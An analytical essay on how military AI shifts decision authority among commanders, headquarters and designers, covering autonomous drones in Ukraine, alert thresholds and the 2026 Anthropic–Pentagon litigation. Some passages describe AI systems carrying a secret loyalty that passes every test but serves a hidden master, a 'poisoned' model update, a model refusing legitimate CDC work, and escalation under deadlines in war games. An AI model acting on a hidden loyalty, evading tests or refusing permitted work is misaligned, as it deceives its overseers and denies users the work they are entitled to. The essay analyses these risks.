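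In 2024 this technology was still rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. One drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the technology spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range ones in 2026, and that these can hit a target after the operator loses contact. Moving vehicles are now a main target. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by drones with a range of 30 to 200 km, and says that Russian jamming has not kept pace.

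Because of jamming, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, but an operator still chooses the target. CSIS wrote in 2025 that Ukrainian forces left engagement decisions to people.

Some Russian drones go further and can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. On December 2, 2026, drones struck Kyiv throughout the day, killing at least 9 people and injuring 49. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said jamming had blocked satellite navigation and radio control over the city, so the drones were hitting it practically "at random" under their own guidance, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

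Here jamming did help move the choice of target to machines, as the hyperwar argument predicts, but the result was poor control. An attacker who is content to hit almost anything in a city loses little by delegating to such a drone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, *α* would be close to 1, because nearly any choice the drone makes would suit the attacker. A commander who wants to hit one command post and spare the hospital next door risks much more by delegating.

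Ukraine also complicates the claim that the person on the spot knows more, because there may be no such person. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry, according to CSIS. Remote operators steered all of them and saw the battle through cameras, as a distant headquarters could have. Jamming could have cut off the operators just as it could have cut off a headquarters. As armies pull soldiers back from the front, the lieutenant loses part of the local knowledge that made him a better choice than headquarters or a machine.

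### Decisions that take minutes or hours

Some decisions must be made too quickly for any person, but many allow enough time. Watling proposes separate military networks partly because tasks differ in how quickly they need data. Directing fire at a moving target needs data with very little delay, whereas the network that carries orders and situation reports between headquarters can tolerate a lot of delay. Deciding whether to commit a reserve or abandon an attack may take hours, so a machine's speed matters little.

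When a decision takes minutes, faster software can help a person stay involved. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by students at the US Military Academy in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. If a column of trucks will be exposed for ten minutes, a crew without the aid fires a minute too late. A crew with the aid has 2.3 minutes to spare, which an officer could use to check whether the trucks are carrying ammunition or villagers, or to look for another target. Which the officer does depends on what commanders reward.

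Even when a drone chooses its own target, a person first makes a slower decision about where to send it. That person has to choose a road and judge who is likely to be using it, and usually has time to ask a unit nearby. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone with a range of 30 to 200 km takes between 18 minutes and two hours to fly its full range. The judgement can go out of date during the flight, and nobody can call the drone back if jamming has cut the link. A lieutenant who expects civilians on the road by the afternoon can refuse to launch the drone.

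## Whether automation gives authority to headquarters or to designers

If the lieutenant refuses to launch the drone, a general watching the same road on a screen hundreds of kilometres away may overrule him. Software may already have marked certain vehicles on both their screens as supply trucks, using categories that an engineer chose a year earlier. The lieutenant could therefore lose authority to headquarters, which can now see what he sees, or to designers, who made part of the decision in advance.

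### A headquarters that sees everything

Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, agree with Allen and Husain that war is becoming too fast for traditional staff work. But they expect a different result, in which machines speed up observing, orienting and acting while the decision moves further up the hierarchy.

Their argument starts with why armies delegated. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, gave his commanders general directives because nobody could direct a vast battlefield in detail. Networks weaken that reason, because a commander who can see and reach every unit may start moving them like chess pieces instead of coaching their leaders. If a political leader can watch a platoon directly, the headquarters in between have less to do, and the leader may bypass them. AI could then displace the leader's own staff, because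 a leader with no experience of war might treat the software as an "all-seeing oracle" and stop consulting officers who know better.

Simonetti and Tripodi compare the German 7th Panzer Division in France in 1940 with the US 1st Marine Division in Iraq in 2003. The Panzer division had great freedom, and its superiors lacked the technology to control it closely. The whole chain of command could watch the Marine division advance, so it had only as much freedom as its superiors chose to give it. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for squads and platoons. These cases are good evidence about networks but provide little evidence about AI, which hardly featured in any of them.

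Some American officers expect AI to continue the trend. Captain Stephanie Albanese argued in 2025 that if AI gives every echelon the same data at once, senior commanders will need subordinates' judgement less, according to *Mission Command*, US Army Transformation and Training Command's collection of summaries of officers' papers.

Missile warfare provides a better reason for central control than a general's curiosity does. Kikuchi reports the argument that one ship's missiles will probably fail against a modern fleet's defences, so several ships have to attack together. Suppose a target can shoot down eight missiles at a time. If three ships each fire four missiles at different times, none get through, but if they fire together, four of the twelve do. The target may also be over the horizon, where only distant sensors can detect it. The naval analyst Dmitry Filipoff concludes that a higher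 commander should hold the authority to fire, and that few concepts could undermine massed fire as much as mission command.

However, coordination does not always require orders from headquarters. Kikuchi also describes a proposal by Tom Clarity in which the ship nearest the enemy chooses the direction and time of attack and the others follow its lead. The captains would need to exchange data briefly and trust each other a great deal.

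### More to see and no more time to decide

A shared picture informs headquarters faster, but headquarters still needs as long to decide, and it now faces decisions from every unit at once. Admiral Ernest King made a similar point in January 1941, when he commanded the US Atlantic Fleet. He complained that orders told subordinates how to do things as well as what to do, and warned that in a war commanders would have neither the time nor the opportunity for such detail.

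Suppose a general commands 30 companies, and each faces one important decision an hour. If each decision takes the general five minutes, all 30 would take 150 minutes, so the general can make only 12 an hour and must leave 18 to someone else. Software that cut the time to two minutes would let the general make all 30, but with no time left to think about the campaign. Three staff officers could share the work, but they would then be making decisions in the general's place. Aghion and Tirole list an overloaded superior among the conditions that give subordinates real authority.

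So a general with a perfect picture can take over any given decision, but can't make them all. This is a good argument against the idea that headquarters will run everything, but even a few interventions can do a lot of damage to mission command. In another of the papers that the US Army Transformation and Training Command summarises, Major Salvatore Corrado describes senior leaders who step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected. Subordinates who experience this often enough stop deciding for themselves. Kikuchi cites staffs at higher headquarters who used chat messages to send ships detailed rudder and engine orders.

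*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in the Defence Horizon Journal, describes AI as helping both headquarters and small units. Headquarters gets a wider view, which tempts it to control everything, while small units get analysis they can use without headquarters. The article predicts that an army's command culture will determine which effect is larger. It also notes that modern sensors produce far more data than people can process. A headquarters that wants to use its wider view therefore needs software to choose which data it looks at, and someone has to decide how the software chooses.

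### Choices made months earlier

A machine that acts in seconds applies choices that people made long before. They chose the examples it learned from, the categories of target it recognises, the confidence threshold for raising an alert, and the number of options it shows a commander. The strong form of the designer argument is that the people who make these choices take over real authority from commanders. Military scholars do not seem to have put it that strongly, and the argument has to be pieced together from narrower claims.

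Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, comes close to arguing that automation gives authority to designers. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, she writes that power increasingly comes from "the capacity to structure choice", and she wants people to keep influence over "framing, thresholds, and intent". But she is mostly thinking of armed forces structuring their enemies' choices, and she does not name designers as a rival to commanders. The Royal Australian Air Force warns in a short learning note that AI can filter options before leaders decide, so that they approve outcomes they "never truly examined". It does not identify who gains the authority that leaders lose. Simonetti and Tripodi add that an AI system is limited by the data its programmers gave it, and may inherit their biases.

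Payne said in his Carnegie Council interview that values, norms and local practices shape how people invent and use technologies, and that rich internet companies have replaced the Pentagon as the main funder of advanced AI. This suggests that military software may contain assumptions from firms whose customers are mostly civilians. Payne's tactical commander, who has never studied the algorithm, would have difficulty noticing them.

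An example with assumed numbers shows how much one setting can matter. Software watches a district for an hour and scores each vehicle from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles a rocket launcher. The district has several hundred vehicles, including 20 launchers. Vehicles that score above a threshold appear as alerts on an officer's screen. She must approve every strike and needs three minutes to check an alert properly, so she can check 20 in the hour.

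| Alert threshold | Alerts in the hour | Launchers among them | Launchers she never sees | Alerts she has no time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 18 | 2 | 40 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the officer has plenty of time and probably makes few mistakes, but more than half the launchers escape without her knowing they were there. At 0.60, nearly all the launchers reach her screen, along with 42 other vehicles. If the alerts arrive in random order and she checks 20 and approves the other 40 without checking them, she can expect to approve strikes on about 28 vehicles that are not launchers. If she ignores those 40 instead, about 12 launchers escape. She could ask the software to put the highest scores first, but then the software would select the 20 vehicles she checks, and they would be the same 20 as at 0.80.

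In each case she keeps the formal authority to approve or refuse. But whoever set the threshold holds much of the real authority, because that setting determined which vehicles she would consider and how carefully. If nobody has told her the setting, she cannot tell whether she is seeing few vehicles because few are there or because the threshold is strict.

### Designers with an aim of their own

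The engineer who chose the threshold probably wanted the officer to succeed, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what could happen if the people who control AI systems wanted power for themselves. Coups have traditionally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Replacing those people with machines would remove that obstacle.

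A head of state could openly make military AI loyal to himself, which would give authority to the top of the hierarchy. A few people at an AI company could instead build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would obey the armed forces in tests and daily use but serve someone else at the decisive moment. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems for its own use.

A secret loyalty would be the most extreme case of designers gaining authority, because the official chain of command would look intact until the day it failed. But for it to work, the armed forces would have to depend heavily on the systems, the loyalty would have to survive every test, and the people who knew of it would have to keep quiet. Davidson and colleagues warn that this could happen, but their warning is not evidence that designers control any army today. It does show why an armed force might care who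 trained its software, even if that software performs perfectly.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over an AI supplier's influence reached the courts. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence agencies had used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet do such work safely and reliably.

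On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His accusation comes much closer to the strong designer argument than anything Annett writes. The Pentagon then excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions.

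Anthropic won the first case on August 27. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Her account of the facts suggests that Anthropic had little control over how the military used Claude. The limits on military use existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It later argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version,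 and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

One of the Pentagon's charges came from Under Secretary Emil Michael, who said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Even if Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been a poor way to exercise command, because a telephone call takes minutes. In an urgent case the exception would come too late and the written limit would apply.

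In the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit instead upheld the other exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over the model was a risk to national security.

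The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, partly because they apply different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". Judge Lin also describes Claude refusing government work in 2025, when the ordinary commercial model rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Both courts therefore accepted that a company's training can affect what government users get from a model, but they disagreed about whether that justified treating the company as a threat.

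On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree. The September ruling stands unless the full court overturns it. In August the government looked likely to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

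The dispute only partly supports the designer argument, whatever the courts decide. A model's refusal can stop an officer from using it for a strike, but it does not let Anthropic order one. The company's written limits were also public, and the Pentagon could reject them and go to another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, still objects that the armed forces face "operational uncertainty" when a vendor they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. He has a point about dependence. Trump allowed six months for replacing Claude, and Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply it, which suggests that it was hard to do without.

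A threshold like the one in the launcher example is more insidious than a written ban because an officer may never learn that it exists. By contrast, everyone could read the two sentences that the Pentagon spent months negotiating over.

### What commanders and governments can take back

Commanders write the rules of engagement and decide whether and where to use a system. This control is real but leaves gaps. For example, a rule that permits attacks on rocket launchers does not specify how closely a vehicle must resemble one. A commander can set that threshold herself if the software allows it and she knows what each setting does.

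If headquarters sets it for everyone, the designer's authority passes to headquarters. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele suggested something similar in a 2020 paper on drone swarms, in which senior commanders would issue their orders as pre-programmed mission profiles or algorithms. A general could then influence thousands of decisions without reviewing any of them, which partly answers the objection that headquarters is too busy to centralise. As with any pre-authorisation, though, the general would be choosing without knowing the particular case.

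Annett would build legal and ethical limits into a model's objectives, interface and thresholds for escalation, instead of relying on occasional outside review. That could make the limits work at machine speed. It would also let whoever translates the law into settings make more of the decisions. A government that follows her advice would therefore need lawyers and officers who can check the translation.

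Governments can also test what they buy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and with established baselines. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Such testing should catch a model that often refuses legitimate orders. It is less likely to catch behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, such as GPT-5.2's escalation under deadlines in Payne's war games. A model with a secret loyalty would be harder still to catch, because its makers would have designed it to pass the tests.

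Owning the system outright would protect a government against a company that withdraws or changes its product. But military engineers would then choose the data and thresholds, and an officer who cannot inspect those choices is no better off than if the company's engineers had made them.

A more basic objection is that designers often do not know what their systems will do, and nobody has real authority over effects they cannot foresee. Judge Lin notes that large language models can give answers that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them. Suppose an engineer trains the launcher software on pictures that happen to include no farm trucks, and it later marks farm trucks as launchers. The engineer caused the error but did not decide that anyone should attack farmers.

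The argument that automation gives authority to designers is therefore most convincing for settings, such as the alert threshold, whose effects designers can predict and officers cannot easily see or change. It is much weaker for the unintended behaviors of a large trained model. When one of those behaviors determines the outcome, the officer loses control without the designer gaining it.
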